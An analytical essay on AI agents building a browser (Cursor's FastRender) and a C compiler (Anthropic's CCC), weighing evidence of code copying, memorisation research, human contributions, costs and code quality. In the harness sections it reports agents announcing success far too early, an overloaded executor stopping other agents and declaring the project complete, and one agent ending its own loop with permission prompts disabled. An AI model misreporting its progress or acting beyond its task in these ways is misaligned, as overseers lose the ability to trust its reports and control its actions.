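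Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis and writes as antirez, tried something closer to the original method. He had one Claude session collect documentation on the Z80, an old processor, and then deleted the session. A new session used the documentation to write an emulator, a program that imitates the processor, while he watched to make sure it didn't go online. It finished in 20 to 30 minutes, producing 1,200 lines of C that passed two demanding sets of tests. Sanfilippo then told fresh sessions of Claude and Codex that the code was probably stolen and asked them to compare it with the major Z80 emulators. They found only similarities that the processor itself or common practice could explain. This is some evidence that a model can write such a program without copying. However, the same model collected the documentation and wrote the emulator, so it could still have drawn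 on other people's emulators that it had memorized.

### Other compilers on the agents' machines

Carlini's agents may not have needed the internet to read other compilers' source code. In beardyw's discussion, the commenter fuhsnn reported that the agents' working directory contained the source code of GNU binutils and of several small C compilers, including SDCC, PCC, chibicc and cproc. The agents had these programs as tests, because a compiler that can compile another compiler handles a good deal of C. But binutils includes an assembler and a linker, and Claude was also trying to write its own versions of both.

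Anthropic's README supports part of this report. It lists TCC, another small C compiler, among the programs that pass their own tests when compiled with CCC. Compiling TCC requires its source code, so the agents must have had access to the source code of at least one other C compiler at some point. Sanfilippo had assumed they had no such access and praised Carlini for it.

The agents had good reason to read some of the files on disk, though having them there doesn't prove they did. If CCC fails on a line of chibicc, the obvious next step is to open chibicc at that line, which may well be part of its parser. Another commenter pointed to a project note on binutils in which Claude was investigating why CCC mishandled some preprocessor lines. The note suggests that agents opened the files, though an agent would learn little from those lines about how to write an assembler.

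A strict clean room would have kept this code away from the agents. For instance, the harness could have compiled the test programs on a separate machine and sent back only a short example of each failure.

FastRender's agents were in a similar position. Cargo downloads libraries as source code, so the agents could read Servo's parsers on their disks, and the repository contained a copy of Taffy. This doesn't contradict anything Cursor claimed, though, because nobody called the browser a clean-room project.

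### The resemblance to chibicc

fuhsnn also reported that CCC and chibicc behave the same way in about 30 edge cases, and found it "hard to believe" that chibicc hadn't influenced CCC's algorithms. fuhsnn maintains a compiler that began as a copy of chibicc, so this is someone who knows its oddities well. But this may also have affected the choice of cases, since a person who has spent years fixing chibicc's faults would naturally check for those faults first.

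A model would plausibly learn from *chibicc* (rui314, 2020), a small compiler written to accompany a book on compilers. Each commit adds one feature in a form that beginners can follow, and the result can compile Git and SQLite. It has no optimiser and produces code only for 64-bit PCs, so it couldn't have supplied CCC's optimisations or CCC's support for ARM and RISC-V. Any influence would be mostly in how CCC reads and interprets C.

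To weigh a shared quirk, one has to ask how often an independent author would have produced it anyway. Suppose that a compiler influenced by chibicc always shares the quirk. If one in 50 independent compilers also has it, finding it in CCC multiplies the odds of influence by 50. These invented examples show how much the result can vary:

| Shared behaviour | Independent compilers that would match | Odds of influence |
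|---|---|---|
| A whole number of type `int` takes four bytes on a PC | Nearly all | Unchanged |
| The last argument of a function is worked out first, where the C standard allows any order | 1 in 2 | Multiplied by 2 |
| The compiler accepts one particular misplaced comma | 1 in 50 | Multiplied by 50 |

Thirty matches may therefore be strong or weak evidence of influence, depending on how often independent compilers would match anyway. If nine in ten would match in each case, all 30 together multiply the odds of influence by only about 24. Just three cases multiply them by 1,000 if one in ten would match. These figures also assume that the cases are unrelated, so ten odd behaviours caused by a single parser shortcut should count as one. Any cases where CCC and chibicc behave differently would count against influence.

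fuhsnn's comment doesn't compare CCC with other small compilers, but it would be easy to run the same 30 cases through TCC, PCC and cproc. If most of them behave like chibicc, the resemblance probably comes from the difficulty of the cases, because small compilers tend to leave out the same hard features. If only CCC and chibicc agree, the case for influence would be strong. Even then, it wouldn't show whether Claude had memorised chibicc or had read it in the working directory.

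### Traces of LLVM and GCC

Lattner wrote that Claude had "effectively translated large swaths" of LLVM and GCC into Rust. He started LLVM, so he is unusually well placed to recognise its influence. He pointed to names in CCC's internal representation of programs, such as GetElementPtr, LLVM's name for an instruction that calculates the address of an array element or a field. An independent author would need such an instruction but probably wouldn't give it that name, so the name is evidence of LLVM's influence.

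But the name shows only that Claude knew LLVM's design. Courses, manuals and many hobby projects use the same vocabulary, so Claude could have learned it without memorising any of LLVM's code. A claim of translation needs passages shown side by side, and Lattner didn't publish any. He also didn't see learning from older compilers as a fault, and said he had learned from GCC himself when he built Clang.

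Lattner also mentioned reports that CCC reproduced standard headers and utility code that strongly resembled existing versions. Copying is hard to judge in CCC's headers for special processor instructions, because they have to use the function names and arguments that programs expect, so every version looks similar. Matching comments or private helper names would be more suspicious, because an author can choose those freely.

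Derek Jones, who has written several commercial compilers and a sentence-by-sentence analysis of the C standard, also suspected copying at first. In Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler*, he reported searching for a selection of CCC's comments and finding no matches. This makes it less likely that Claude pasted whole files. But Jones noted that the parts that read C and produce machine code have few comments, so his search covered them poorly. And someone translating C into Rust would probably rewrite the comments anyway.

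In *Re: Analysis on Anthropic's LLM generated C compiler*, Waldek Hebisch replied to Jones that he thought a model was quite unlikely to repeat its training code by accident, though special prompts can make it do so. He also pointed out that renaming variables, changing control structures and splitting up functions are mechanical steps that can make code look quite different. The part of CCC's first version that splits C into words and symbols looked to him like something from a textbook, but he added that there are only so many sensible ways to organise a compiler. If he is right, neither the familiar design nor the lack of matching text is strong evidence either way, because both would be likely with or without copying.

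He also suggested that models trained on Git histories are more likely to repeat changes to code than the code itself. This is speculative, but if true, it would make chibicc an especially good source, since its author rewrites its Git history so that each commit covers one step.

logicprog, a commenter in beardyw's discussion, thought that the choice of Rust ruled out copying. Most C compilers are written in C, and Rust's strict rules about memory force programmers to organise a large program differently. That is a good argument against a line-by-line translation of a whole compiler. It is weaker for single functions, such as one that works out the type of an expression, which can often be translated with few changes.

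Sanfilippo argued that the assembler should have been the easiest part to reproduce from memory, yet Claude had trouble with it. The argument is stronger if fuhsnn is right that the source of GNU's assembler was in the working directory. CCC's assembler was probably still at fault when harshanu.space's kernel build failed, which would be odd if Claude had closely followed a working assembler. However, this evidence is only about the assembler, so it can't rule out copying in the parser.

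### How often models repeat training code

Research on memorisation supports Hebisch on accidental copying, with some qualifications. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested three models whose training data is public. When a model was given the opening of a training document, its longest exact match with the training data averaged 25 to 32 tokens, or word fragments. With ordinary sentences as prompts, the average was 13 to 18. But with no prompt, the models often reproduced as much as they did with the openings, mostly licences, code and templates that appear many times in the data.

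An agent's work on its own compiler is probably closer to the ordinary prompts than to the test designed to draw out memorised text. But if the agent has just opened a file from chibicc, its conversation contains part of a document the model may have seen in training, which brings it closer to that test. Files on disk could therefore also make the model more likely to reproduce memorised code.

Searching for matching text would also miss a lot. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, looked for functions that a model reproduces in a different form. They gave each model a function's first line and the code before it, and had it write the rest. A coding agent then ran the original and the new version on the same inputs. They counted a function as memorised in this sense if three things were true:

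- the new version gave the same results on at least 80% of the inputs
- its text differed from the original
- an earlier version of the model, from before its training on that data, couldn't do the same

Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met these conditions. The rates were highest for C and Rust, the languages that matter most for CCC. For the largest model tested, comparing the text missed 92% of the functions that matched in behaviour. This undermines Jones's search as evidence of originality. It also undermines logicprog's argument, since a model can evidently keep a function's logic while changing its structure.

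The percentages don't apply to CCC. The researchers chose functions with distinctive logic and prompted the models with the original surrounding code, both of which should raise the rate. But their models were probably much smaller than Claude Opus 4.6, and larger models memorised more. Recent commercial models sometimes reproduce code during normal programming tasks. Meeus and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real bugs, after finding that leading models could reproduce the official fixes almost word for word.

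### The browser and Servo

One might expect FastRender to contain more recognisable copying than CCC, because Servo is also written in Rust and an agent could reuse its code without translating it. In pavlov's discussion, benhoyt described a similar case. He had written a Go interpreter for AWK, a text-processing language, and believed it was the only one until someone used AI to make another, which he thought copied freely from his.

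The published evidence about the browser is thin. In the same discussion, a commenter called pera quoted a function from FastRender and one from Stylo, Servo's CSS engine. Both report whether a page is in quirks mode, in which browsers imitate the mistakes of much older ones. The functions have the same name and comment, "The quirks mode of the document", but FastRender's returns a stored value, while Stylo's gets the value from another part of the program.

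This is a weak match because quirks mode is the standard term, Rust programmers usually name such a function after the value it returns, and the comment just repeats the name. Servo's selectors library, which FastRender uses openly, also has a type called QuirksMode, so an agent could have taken the name from there.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg et al., 2026) shows how misleading short matches can be. It tested whether a model could continue Wikipedia passages word for word for ten tokens. The model succeeded about 24% as often on passages written after its training as on passages it had trained on, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was just predictable text. A one-line Rust function is probably more predictable than an encyclopedia article.

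pera linked to another pair of passages as well, but two examples say little about a program with more than a million lines. They are compatible with what nicoburns and Terzian thought after looking at the code, which was that it resembled existing engines in places but wasn't a copy of one. Nor would it prove much if agents mentioned Servo or Chromium in their planning notes, since human browser developers also study how other engines solve a problem.

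Another commenter asked Lin to name any component that didn't clearly resemble something in an existing engine. This is an unreasonable test, because web standards specify what the components must do and often the exact steps for doing it. Long passages that share arbitrary choices, such as an unusual order of cases or an unnecessary variable, would be better evidence of copying.

### The legal position

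Copyright protects the way a program is written, but not the ideas behind it or the rules of the C language. Someone who independently writes similar code hasn't infringed. It is unsettled whether a model's output can count as independent if the model trained on the original code or could read it while working. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), no court has ruled on this even in the simpler case where a user gives the model the original.

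The dispute over chardet could have produced such a ruling. Earlier versions of chardet used the LGPL, which requires modified versions to stay under the same terms, and Blanchard released his rewrite under the much looser MIT licence. Mark Pilgrim, the original author, objected that Blanchard had no right to change the licence because Blanchard had worked on the old code for years. Blanchard answered with results from JPlag, a tool that looks for long runs of matching code even if the names have changed. The rewrite was at most 1.29% similar to the previous release, whereas other releases were about 80% to 93% similar. However, Willison noted that Claude had looked at one file from the old version during the rewrite and had very likely trained on chardet.

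Richard Fontana, who helped write the current version of the LGPL, saw no basis yet for requiring the rewrite to use that licence, because nobody had identified any protected code that remained in the rewrite. The dispute hadn't reached a court by June 2026, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026).

Moumoula and colleagues tested how much a low JPlag score proves by having agents rewrite six Python projects from scratch with the original code available. Of 54 rewrites, 42 scored below 25% and six scored below 5%. An agent can therefore have full access to a program and still produce a rewrite that looks unrelated. The scores also varied so much that the same agent with the same instructions could score above 25% on one run and below it on another. Blanchard's figure supports his claim that little of the old text survived, but it doesn't rule out that the old code influenced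 the new.

The legal consequences for CCC depend on which project it supposedly copied. chibicc has a permissive licence, so even direct copying would mainly oblige Anthropic to include chibicc's copyright notice. GCC and binutils use the GPL, which requires programs derived from them to be distributed on the same terms. A substantial passage from either in CCC would be a more serious problem than 30 behaviours shared with chibicc, but no one appears to have published such a passage.

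Anthropic might also have trouble stopping others from copying CCC. Copyright requires meaningful human authorship, according to *Vibe Coding*, and according to the README, Claude wrote all of the code. Anthropic had a related problem in March 2026, when it accidentally published about 512,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its coding agent. Within two days, other people published AI-written rewrites. Anthropic's copyright notices got direct copies taken down, but not the rewrites.

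### Evidence that could settle it

Anthropic could answer the question about the working directory by releasing records of what the agents read. Carlini's harness saved a log for each of nearly 2,000 sessions, but those logs may not be enough, because Claude Code normally prints only its final answer when run the way his script runs it. Full transcripts would show every file an agent opened. If an agent had opened chibicc's parser shortly before writing the same part of CCC, that would be strong evidence of influence. If no agent had opened it, the resemblance would have to come from training or general knowledge.

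Someone could also repeat the experiment without the other compilers on disk and run fuhsnn's 30 cases again. This would cost about $20,000 with the original model. If most of the matches disappeared, those compilers probably caused them, although two runs could differ by chance.

Similarity tools are less promising. *Launder-Bench* (Hu, Pu et al., 2026) tested whether detection tools could tell an agent's rewrites of existing programs from independent programs in the same field. The agent described each program's behaviour and then rebuilt it with the original code hidden. The best general tool scored a related pair higher than an unrelated one about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It reached 83% when the original and the rewrite were both in Java. Comparing FastRender with Servo would therefore be more informative than comparing CCC with chibicc, which are written in different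 languages.

Any such comparison also needs independent programs as a control. In Moumoula and colleagues' study, rewrites kept about half of the original's distinctive details, such as unusual constants and settings, far more than unrelated projects shared with it. But independent programs written for the same task often shared just as many. For CCC, the best control would be a C compiler written in Rust by someone who had never read chibicc.

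Anthropic and OpenAI could also search their own training data for passages from the two projects, as Barmina and colleagues did with public data. This would find verbatim copying fairly reliably but would miss code that a model had restructured. Training a new model on data without any compilers would test the role of training more directly, but it would be extremely expensive, and the result could be hard to interpret, because a model that failed to write a compiler might have lacked code to copy or might never have learned how compilers work.

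## What people contributed and what the agents did alone

The agents typed almost all of the code in both projects, wherever they learned to write it. But someone also has to choose the goal, settle the main design, supply tests, coordinate the work, repair what breaks and decide which version to publish. A person who does some of these things can determine much of what the program becomes without writing any code.

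It is more useful to judge people's contribution by what would have happened without each job they did than by counting lines. Their share of the lines is near zero, but a short test script can matter more than a thousand lines of code. The table gives a rough division of the work, based mostly on what Lin and Carlini wrote. Neither said how many hours he spent.

| Job | FastRender | CCC |
|---|---|---|
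| Goal | Lin | Carlini |
| Design | Agents, within Lin's instructions | Agents, with some requirements from Carlini |
| Tests and feedback | Web standards, the Rust compiler and screenshot comparisons that Cursor set up | Public test suites and Carlini's own tests |
| Coordination | Planner agents, in a harness that Cursor's staff designed | The agents themselves, using Carlini's lock files |
| Code | Agents, plus Lin's earlier JavaScript parser | Agents |
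| Repair | Agents during runs; unclear for 16 January | Agents, guided by Carlini's tests |
| Publication | Cursor | Anthropic |

### Cursor's failed designs

Lin started with a single agent, Claude Opus 4.5. He asked it for a detailed plan for a browser engine and told it to "keep going" whenever it stopped. It lost track of what it was doing and often announced success far too early. He then had an agent map the dependencies between parts of the browser, and he started agents on those parts by hand. They produced more code, but it wasn't much better, because the agents couldn't communicate. Lin later switched to OpenAI's models, which followed instructions more precisely, and built a harness for many agents.

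In the first version, all the agents were equals and shared one file. Each agent read the file to see what the others were doing, chose a task and recorded it there. To stop two agents from changing the file at once, an agent had to take a lock before writing and release it afterwards. According to Lin, agents held the lock for too long, forgot to release it or tried to take it when they weren't allowed to. Twenty agents slowed to the pace of one to three, and more prompting didn't help.

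Lin next tried removing the lock. Any agent could read the file at any time, and a write failed only if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This reduced the waiting, but the agents still chose small, safe changes and avoided hard problems, since none was responsible for the whole browser.

He then gave the agents different roles. A planner wrote a plan, a lead agent called the executor carried it out with workers, and a judge decided whether to start another round. This worked better, but the slowest worker held up the other agents, and the plan couldn't change until the next round.

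To make the system more flexible, Lin let the executor do the planning too and removed the judge. The executor now had to research, plan, hand out tasks, check on workers, review and edit code, merge it and decide when the project was finished. It started to sleep at random, stop other agents, do the work itself and declare the project complete. Lin concluded that he had overloaded it.

In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole browser and writes no code. It can hand an area, such as CSS, to a sub-planner, which can create sub-planners of its own. A worker completes one task in its own copy of the repository and reports to the planner that requested the task. The report includes any doubts and departures from the task, which the planner can consider when it creates more tasks. Lin also tried having one agent check and merge all the workers' output, but he removed it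 because hundreds of workers had to wait for it.

It is unclear whether a judge agent took part in the week-long run. In January, Lin described a judge that ran at the end of each cycle, and Goldman also listed judges among the agents. But in February, Lin wrote that he had removed the judge before reaching the final design.

People made most of the important decisions about the harness. Lin and his colleagues recorded everything the agents did, looked for repeated failures and chose what to try next. AI helped them search the records, through Cursor's product. But Lin wrote that "taste, judgement, and direction came from humans".

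Designing the harness takes little credit for the browser away from the agents, because the harness is a system of planners and workers that contains no knowledge of HTML or layout. Cursor can also reuse it, and Lin reported in February that it had needed no more major changes. A person who told the agents how to lay out a table would have contributed more directly to the browser.

### Instructions between runs

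Although people could only stop a run once it had started, they looked at the results between runs and rewrote the instructions. Lin gave several examples:

- The first instructions told agents to implement the web standards and fix bugs. Agents went deep into obscure features that websites rarely use, because nobody had told them what to do first.
- Lin had assumed that the agents would make the browser reasonably fast. They balanced speed against their other goals only after he added explicit instructions and time limits.
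- Some of the agents' code used up more and more memory or froze. Lin wrote that people would notice this but agents often didn't, so the system needed tools to control such programs and recover.
- When the instructions asked planners to "generate many tasks", they created only a few. Asking for 20 to 100 made them much more ambitious.

Lin's early instructions also led to a simple browser whose architecture couldn't support JavaScript or the other features of a full browser. He blamed the specification, not the agents. The missing rule on libraries was a similar oversight.

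These corrections pointed out what was wrong with the result and mostly left the agents to find a solution, as a demanding customer would rather than a programmer. But someone had to notice each problem, and the agents often hadn't. The corrections could also build up from one run to the next, since at least some code carried over. For example, the vendored copy of Taffy dated from the project's earliest days.

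Cursor's claim of autonomy is well supported for a single run, if Lin's description of the harness is accurate. In the longest run, the agents used their tools about ten million times over a week, far too often for anyone to have approved each action. But the claim doesn't hold for the whole project, which took about three weeks and included several rounds of human correction. Cursor also wrote separate instructions for each of the browser's streams of work, so the agents didn't divide the work entirely by themselves, even at the broadest level.

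Terzian, the Servo maintainer, argued in a reply to wilsonzlin that a project like this needs people at every level of design. He would use agents only to add features that follow patterns human experts have set or approved.

### The repair of 16 January

People have argued most about who fixed the browser after the announcement. The first commit to compile after the 100 failures dates from 2:15 a.m. Pacific time on 16 January. Lin told critics that the errors "have now been resolved" but did not say who had resolved them. One commenter asked whether the fix came from an agent working alone, an agent following Lin's orders, or a person. Another found a commit that named Cursor Agent, the company's coding agent, as its author.

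embedding-shapes then published a list of commits and pointed out that the author names kept changing around the time of the repair. Some of the email addresses ended in "ec2.internal", which is typical of machines that Amazon rents out in its cloud. A commenter explained that Git makes up such an address from the names of the account and the machine if nobody has configured one. embedding-shapes replied that the account "Ubuntu" appeared only twice, compared with more than 3,700 times for "root". People normally use the Ubuntu account when they log in to one of these machines by hand, so embedding-shapes was hinting that a person had logged in and made those two commits.

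In pavlov's discussion, embedding-shapes wrote that Cursor's staff seemed to have "manually patched it up in the end". Another programmer had also noticed the names and thought the fix was manual.

The names on the commits are weak evidence of whether a person or an agent wrote the code. Git records whatever name is configured on a machine and doesn't check who is using it. An agent on an engineer's laptop will usually commit under the engineer's name, and an engineer who corrects a typo on a machine set up for agents can commit under the agents' name. Lin and his colleagues also controlled the harness by logging in to its machine, so an agent that one of them started by hand could have made the two Ubuntu commits. The changing names do suggest that the commits came from several machines or accounts.

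Git recorded the first working commit in Pacific time, whereas cloud machines normally use universal time. The commit therefore probably came from a computer set to Pacific time, such as an employee's laptop. This makes it slightly more likely that a person was involved, but that person could have been asking an agent for fixes or merging work agents had already done.

Lin said he fixed the builds and the CI by merging a newer snapshot of the agents' work. Posting as wilsonzlin, he added that the harness sometimes left the repository incomplete but that it "does converge". If his account is right, the agents had made more progress somewhere the public couldn't see, and Lin's part was to choose a version and publish it. His account also fits the changing names, since a merge can bring in commits from other machines. But he didn't say whether anyone had cleaned up the snapshot first. Someone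 later asked him what he had done after the complaints and who had made the commits, and he doesn't seem to have answered.

In February, Lin wrote that the system had made "the vast majority of the commits" during its week-long run, which implies that it hadn't made all of them. But people didn't necessarily make the rest. Agents in earlier runs could have made some, and embedding-shapes found one by Jules, Google's coding agent.

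A fully manual repair would contradict the broader claim that agents had produced a usable browser without help, but not Lin's claim about the run, because the repair came after he had announced the result. The repair probably took little work, but other people couldn't use the browser without it.

embedding-shapes asked Lin to state how much of the code the agents had written autonomously and how much people had steered. Nobody can work this out from the commit names. A comparison of the last broken version with the first working one would help, because a few small corrections would suggest a targeted repair, while thousands of changed lines would fit Lin's account of a newer snapshot. Cursor could provide much better evidence by publishing its logs. The harness saved every message and command with the time, so the logs for 14 to 16 January should show whether its agents wrote the fixes.

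### Carlini's loop and lock files

Carlini's much simpler script restarted Claude Code in an endless loop with the same instructions, which told Claude to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work and continue until the compiler was perfect. The script also turned off permission requests, so Claude Code could run commands without anyone's approval. One agent accidentally ended its own loop by stopping every running copy of the program that executed the script.

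Each of the 16 agents worked in its own container, an isolated environment with its own files. The agent copied the shared repository into the container, made its changes there and sent them back. Carlini used no planner or lead agent. An agent usually picked what he called the "next most obvious" problem.

Lock files kept two agents from choosing the same task. Suppose two agents try to claim the work on C's `if` statement. Each creates a file called `parse_if_statement.txt` in a folder of current tasks and sends it to the shared repository. Git accepts the first file and rejects the second, because the second agent's copy of the repository is out of date. That agent downloads the latest version, finds the other agent's file and picks another task. When the first agent finishes, it merges its work with the other agents' work and deletes its lock file.

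Locks worked for Carlini's 16 agents after failing for Lin's 20, probably because Carlini's agents created a separate file for each task, while Lin's all needed the same file. If an agent forgot to remove a lock, it blocked one task in Carlini's system but could block every agent in Lin's.

Carlini's tests probably helped too. Lin's agents avoided hard problems when they could choose freely, but the tests for a hard problem keep failing until somebody solves it. Carlini was also using a newer model, so the harnesses aren't the only difference. His system still broke down when there was only one large task, the Linux kernel, until he used GCC to divide it.

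### What Carlini supplied

Carlini's main contributions were:

- existing compiler test suites, and new tests for mistakes he saw Claude make
- scripts that built open-source programs with CCC and checked the results
- the CI pipeline, with stricter rules to keep new code from breaking old features
- special roles for some agents, including removing duplicate code, speeding up the compiler, improving the programs it produced, criticising its design and writing documentation
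- some design requirements, such as support for several kinds of processor

Carlini also told the agents to use static single assignment (SSA), a way of representing a program inside the compiler so that each variable gets a value only once. If a program sets `x` to 1 and later to 2, the compiler treats them as two variables, `x1` and `x2`, so it can easily tell which value a later instruction uses. Compilers commonly use SSA to make optimisation easier. Carlini left Claude to work out how to implement it.

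Carlini had to design the tests to suit a language model. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the tests printed a few lines and saved the rest in a file. Each error appeared on one line with the word ERROR, which made errors easy to search for. New sessions began with no memory of earlier ones, so he told agents to keep notes on their progress.

Claude also had no sense of time and would spend hours running tests, so Carlini added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same sample, which let it see whether a change had broken something, but different agents got different samples. With 16 independent samples of 10%, a given test had about an 81% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁶) of being in at least one. With samples of 1%, the chance was only about 15%. Agents would still have needed full runs or new samples to find failures in the tests that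 no sample included.

Some of this help was essential, especially the CI and the new method of testing the kernel. He can reasonably claim that Claude wrote the compiler by itself, but there is little reason to think that the same agents would have got as far with only his description of the goal.

A human-written paragraph in Anthropic's *Claude's C Compiler* describes the human part more briefly. Its writer reported guiding some of the process "by writing test cases that Claude was told to pass" but never working with Claude interactively to fix bugs or comment on code quality. This account is consistent with Carlini's post but leaves out the agents' roles, the CI and the design requirements. Carlini also thanked eight colleagues by name, and many others at Anthropic, for their "assistance and contributions" without saying what they had done.

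Outsiders can't confirm from the commit history that Claude wrote all the code, for the same reason that they can't tell who repaired the browser. But the compiler's remaining faults are mild evidence that Carlini left the coding to Claude. He wrote that he had tried hard to fix several of them and hadn't fully succeeded, and someone willing to write code by hand could probably have fixed at least a few.

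### Tokens and money

Model providers usually charge by the token, and more for output than for input. Carlini's agents used 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens, which cost just under $20,000 in total. That is about $10 for each of the nearly 2,000 sessions, or 20 cents per line of the finished compiler.

Input made up 93% of the tokens, because an agent has to read code before changing it and its harness resends the conversation after every action. This is a normal proportion. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that input accounts for 90% of token use at Cursor.

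The $20,000 doesn't include Carlini's time or his earlier attempts with other Claude 4 models, which may have helped him develop the tests and instructions. Someone starting without those tests and instructions would probably have to spend more.

Cursor never said how much the browser cost to build. Buntz described Lin's token budget as "essentially unlimited", and Lin wrote only that the agents had used "trillions of tokens". Some outsiders guessed 10 to 20 trillion.

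The screen from a later run that Lin shared with Willison makes it possible to test this guess. With 9 planners and 111 tasks in progress, about 120 agents had used 12.9 billion input tokens and 0.5 billion output tokens in almost 46 hours, or about 13.4 billion in total. The browser's main run lasted about a week, or 168 hours, with 2,000 agents at its peak:

13.4 billion ÷ (120 agents × 45.9 hours) ≈ 2.4 million tokens per agent per hour

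2.4 million × 2,000 agents × 168 hours ≈ 0.8 trillion tokens

The guess of 10 to 20 trillion is 12 to 24 times as high. But the calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The counter on the screen included all input, even text that the model had recently processed. If it left out repeated text, the real total could be much higher.
- About 120 agents were active throughout the 46 hours. They had finished only 232 tasks, so 111 constantly busy workers would have needed about 22 hours per task. There may well have been fewer agents for much of the run. With an average of 30, the estimate for the week would rise to 3.3 trillion.
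- All 2,000 agents worked for the whole week. Lin gave that number as a peak, so the average was probably lower, which would reduce the estimate.
- Agents in the January run used tokens at about the same rate as agents in the later one.

Lin's count of ten million tool calls is a separate check. If the harness sent one request to the model for each call, 0.8 trillion tokens would mean about 80,000 per request, which is plausible for an agent working on a large program. Ten trillion would mean a million per request, but GPT-5.2 could handle only 400,000 at once, which would limit the total to 4 trillion. The outsiders' guess is almost certainly too high for the main run, unless Lin's count left out a large share of the requests.

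The estimate of 0.8 trillion tokens is also lower than Lin's "trillions". He may have been counting the whole three-week project, or the later run may have used fewer tokens per agent than the main one. A project total of a few trillion would fit most of the evidence.

Using 0.8 trillion tokens in the same proportions would cost about $1.8 million at OpenAI's list prices for GPT-5.2 ($1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens). OpenAI charged a tenth as much for input it had recently processed, so if nine-tenths of the input qualified, the cost would fall to about $700,000, still 35 times what Anthropic reported for the compiler.

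## How good the resulting software was

A large amount of code is weak evidence of ability if nobody can build on it. Hundreds of agents can easily write a million lines in a week, but it is much harder to write them so that the next agent, or a person, can find the right function and change it without breaking something else. Cursor claimed that its agents had managed this. In the critique on emsh.cat, embedding-shapes quoted Lin's statement that, despite the size of the code, "new agents can still understand it". To check that claim, someone has to read the code, measure it or try to change it, because opening a web page in the browser doesn't show whether the code can be understood.

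### Scores for the browser's code

Software Improvement Group ran FastRender's public repository through Sigrid, its own product for assessing software. Sigrid examines code without running it, so its results don't show how well the browser displays pages. The firm published three:

- Size: about 110 person-years of work, at the average productivity of Rust programmers.
- Maintainability, or how easily people can understand, change and test the code: 1.3 stars out of 5. This is among the worst 5% of the systems the firm sees.
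- Architecture, or how cleanly the program divides into parts that people can change or replace separately: 2.1 stars out of 5.

The firm aims for four stars in a new system. It estimates that a change to FastRender would take about four times as long as a comparable change to a four-star program.

The figure of 110 person-years is an amount of code converted into time, so it doesn't measure quality. A bloated program gets a higher figure than a compact one that does the same job. The firm didn't specify which files it had included. The figure works out to about 29,000 lines per programmer per year if the firm used the 3.16 million lines that Buntz counted, or about 12,000 if it used the 1.3 million that the agents probably wrote. If the firm counted vendored libraries, some of the 110 person-years represent code that other people wrote.

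Vendored code probably doesn't explain the low maintainability score, because the layout and style components also had low ratings, and the agents seem to have written most of the code in both.

Software Improvement Group ended its article with an advertisement for Sigrid, and it has an interest in persuading companies that AI-written code needs inspection. It had less freedom in setting the scores than in interpreting them, because it rates tens of thousands of systems with the same models. The estimate about slower changes presumably comes from human teams, and agents may cope better or worse with tangled code. The firm argued that current AI models struggle with such code too, but it cited no test of this. It also argued against generating a new browser every week, partly because of the cost. It based that cost on the guess of 10 to 20 trillion tokens, which is almost certainly too high.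 It objected more convincingly that every new version would need a fresh security review.

### What browser developers thought

Terzian, the Servo maintainer, read some of the code and called it "a tangle of spaghetti" in his reply to wilsonzlin. He wrote that he could make out little of it, although he is a browser expert. He could immediately find his way around Ladybird, another independent browser, which he doesn't work on but whose code follows web standards he knows. This was one reader's informal comparison, but it tested roughly what a maintainability score is supposed to predict, and the result agrees with Sigrid's.

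Terzian's most specific complaint was about the rendering loop, which decides when the browser runs scripts, recalculates the layout and redraws the page. He wrote that the design of FastRender's loop made no sense and didn't follow the HTML standard, which sets an order for these steps. A game that moves a character 60 times a second, for instance, relies on the browser to run its script before each redraw. People who tried the browser in January couldn't have noticed the problem, because JavaScript was off and a page without scripts can look right even if the loop is wrong.

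Terzian had conceded that the engine was not copied and did more than wire existing code together, but he thought that its design "could never support anything resembling a real-world web engine". "Never" is stronger than his evidence supports, because agents can replace a badly designed loop as well as write one, though someone would first have to tell them that the design was wrong.

Oliver Medhurst, a former Mozilla engineer who takes part in the committee that standardises JavaScript, was less critical. In The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*, he said it was impressive that the browser somewhat worked and that the agents could manage so much code, even poorly. He thought it was fair to call the project a demonstration, but "definitely not a good browser engine, objectively". He also thought it was very bloated, because Ladybird and Servo do much more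 with about a million lines each.

Medhurst's size comparison is partly unfair, because the agents' own code probably came to about 1.3 million lines, only slightly more than his figures for the other two. His criticism is still reasonable, because FastRender did less than either and left flexbox and grid layout to a library.

Jason Gorman, who runs the software consultancy Codemanship, was harsher, telling The Register that the project proved agents can produce broken software on a large scale. The version people first downloaded was broken, but that description was less accurate for the one that displayed Wikipedia a week later. According to Red Hot Cyber's *A working browser built with AI using 3 million lines of code* (2026), Gorman also argued that lines and commits measure output, not productivity. He asked when, in a week of continuous coding, anyone would have collected feedback from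 users. That is a fair objection to treating three million lines as an achievement in itself, but his wider claims about AI and productivity would need evidence from many projects.

### The reply that both were experiments

Lin had told Willison that nobody at Cursor meant the browser for real use. Software Improvement Group accepted this and wrote that the browser's low scores were "not a failure" for an experiment. Topoleski, Cursor's chief operating officer, said that there were "a lot of bugs at the end", and Buntz noticed black boxes in the demonstration where pictures should have been.

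The reply answers complaints that FastRender can't replace Chrome, but it doesn't justify ignoring the quality of the code. Lin wanted to find out how far agents could get with projects that take human teams months, and a low score is part of the answer. If the code is so tangled that each change takes longer than the last, the agents will get less done in a second week of work than in the first.

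The reply works better for the compiler, because Carlini had published many of its failures himself. Later testers could measure how slowly the programs it compiled ran and look for faults he hadn't mentioned.

### The compiler's design

Two compiler experts who read CCC's code thought much more highly of it than Terzian did of the browser's code. Lattner found that the first major commit already laid out a classic compiler structure, and he admired the design documents for the main parts. He compared CCC to what "a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project". He saw nothing new in its techniques, which universities teach and existing compilers use.

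Jones wrote in Shape of Code that he was surprised by how well organised CCC's code was. It had 106,000 lines in 351 files, and each of the 32 source directories had its own guide, averaging 560 lines. But he found the style unusual, with chains of function calls that ended in something as small as setting a value. CCC handled many of the obscure examples from his book on the C standard, including some on complex numbers and difficult rules about where a name is valid.

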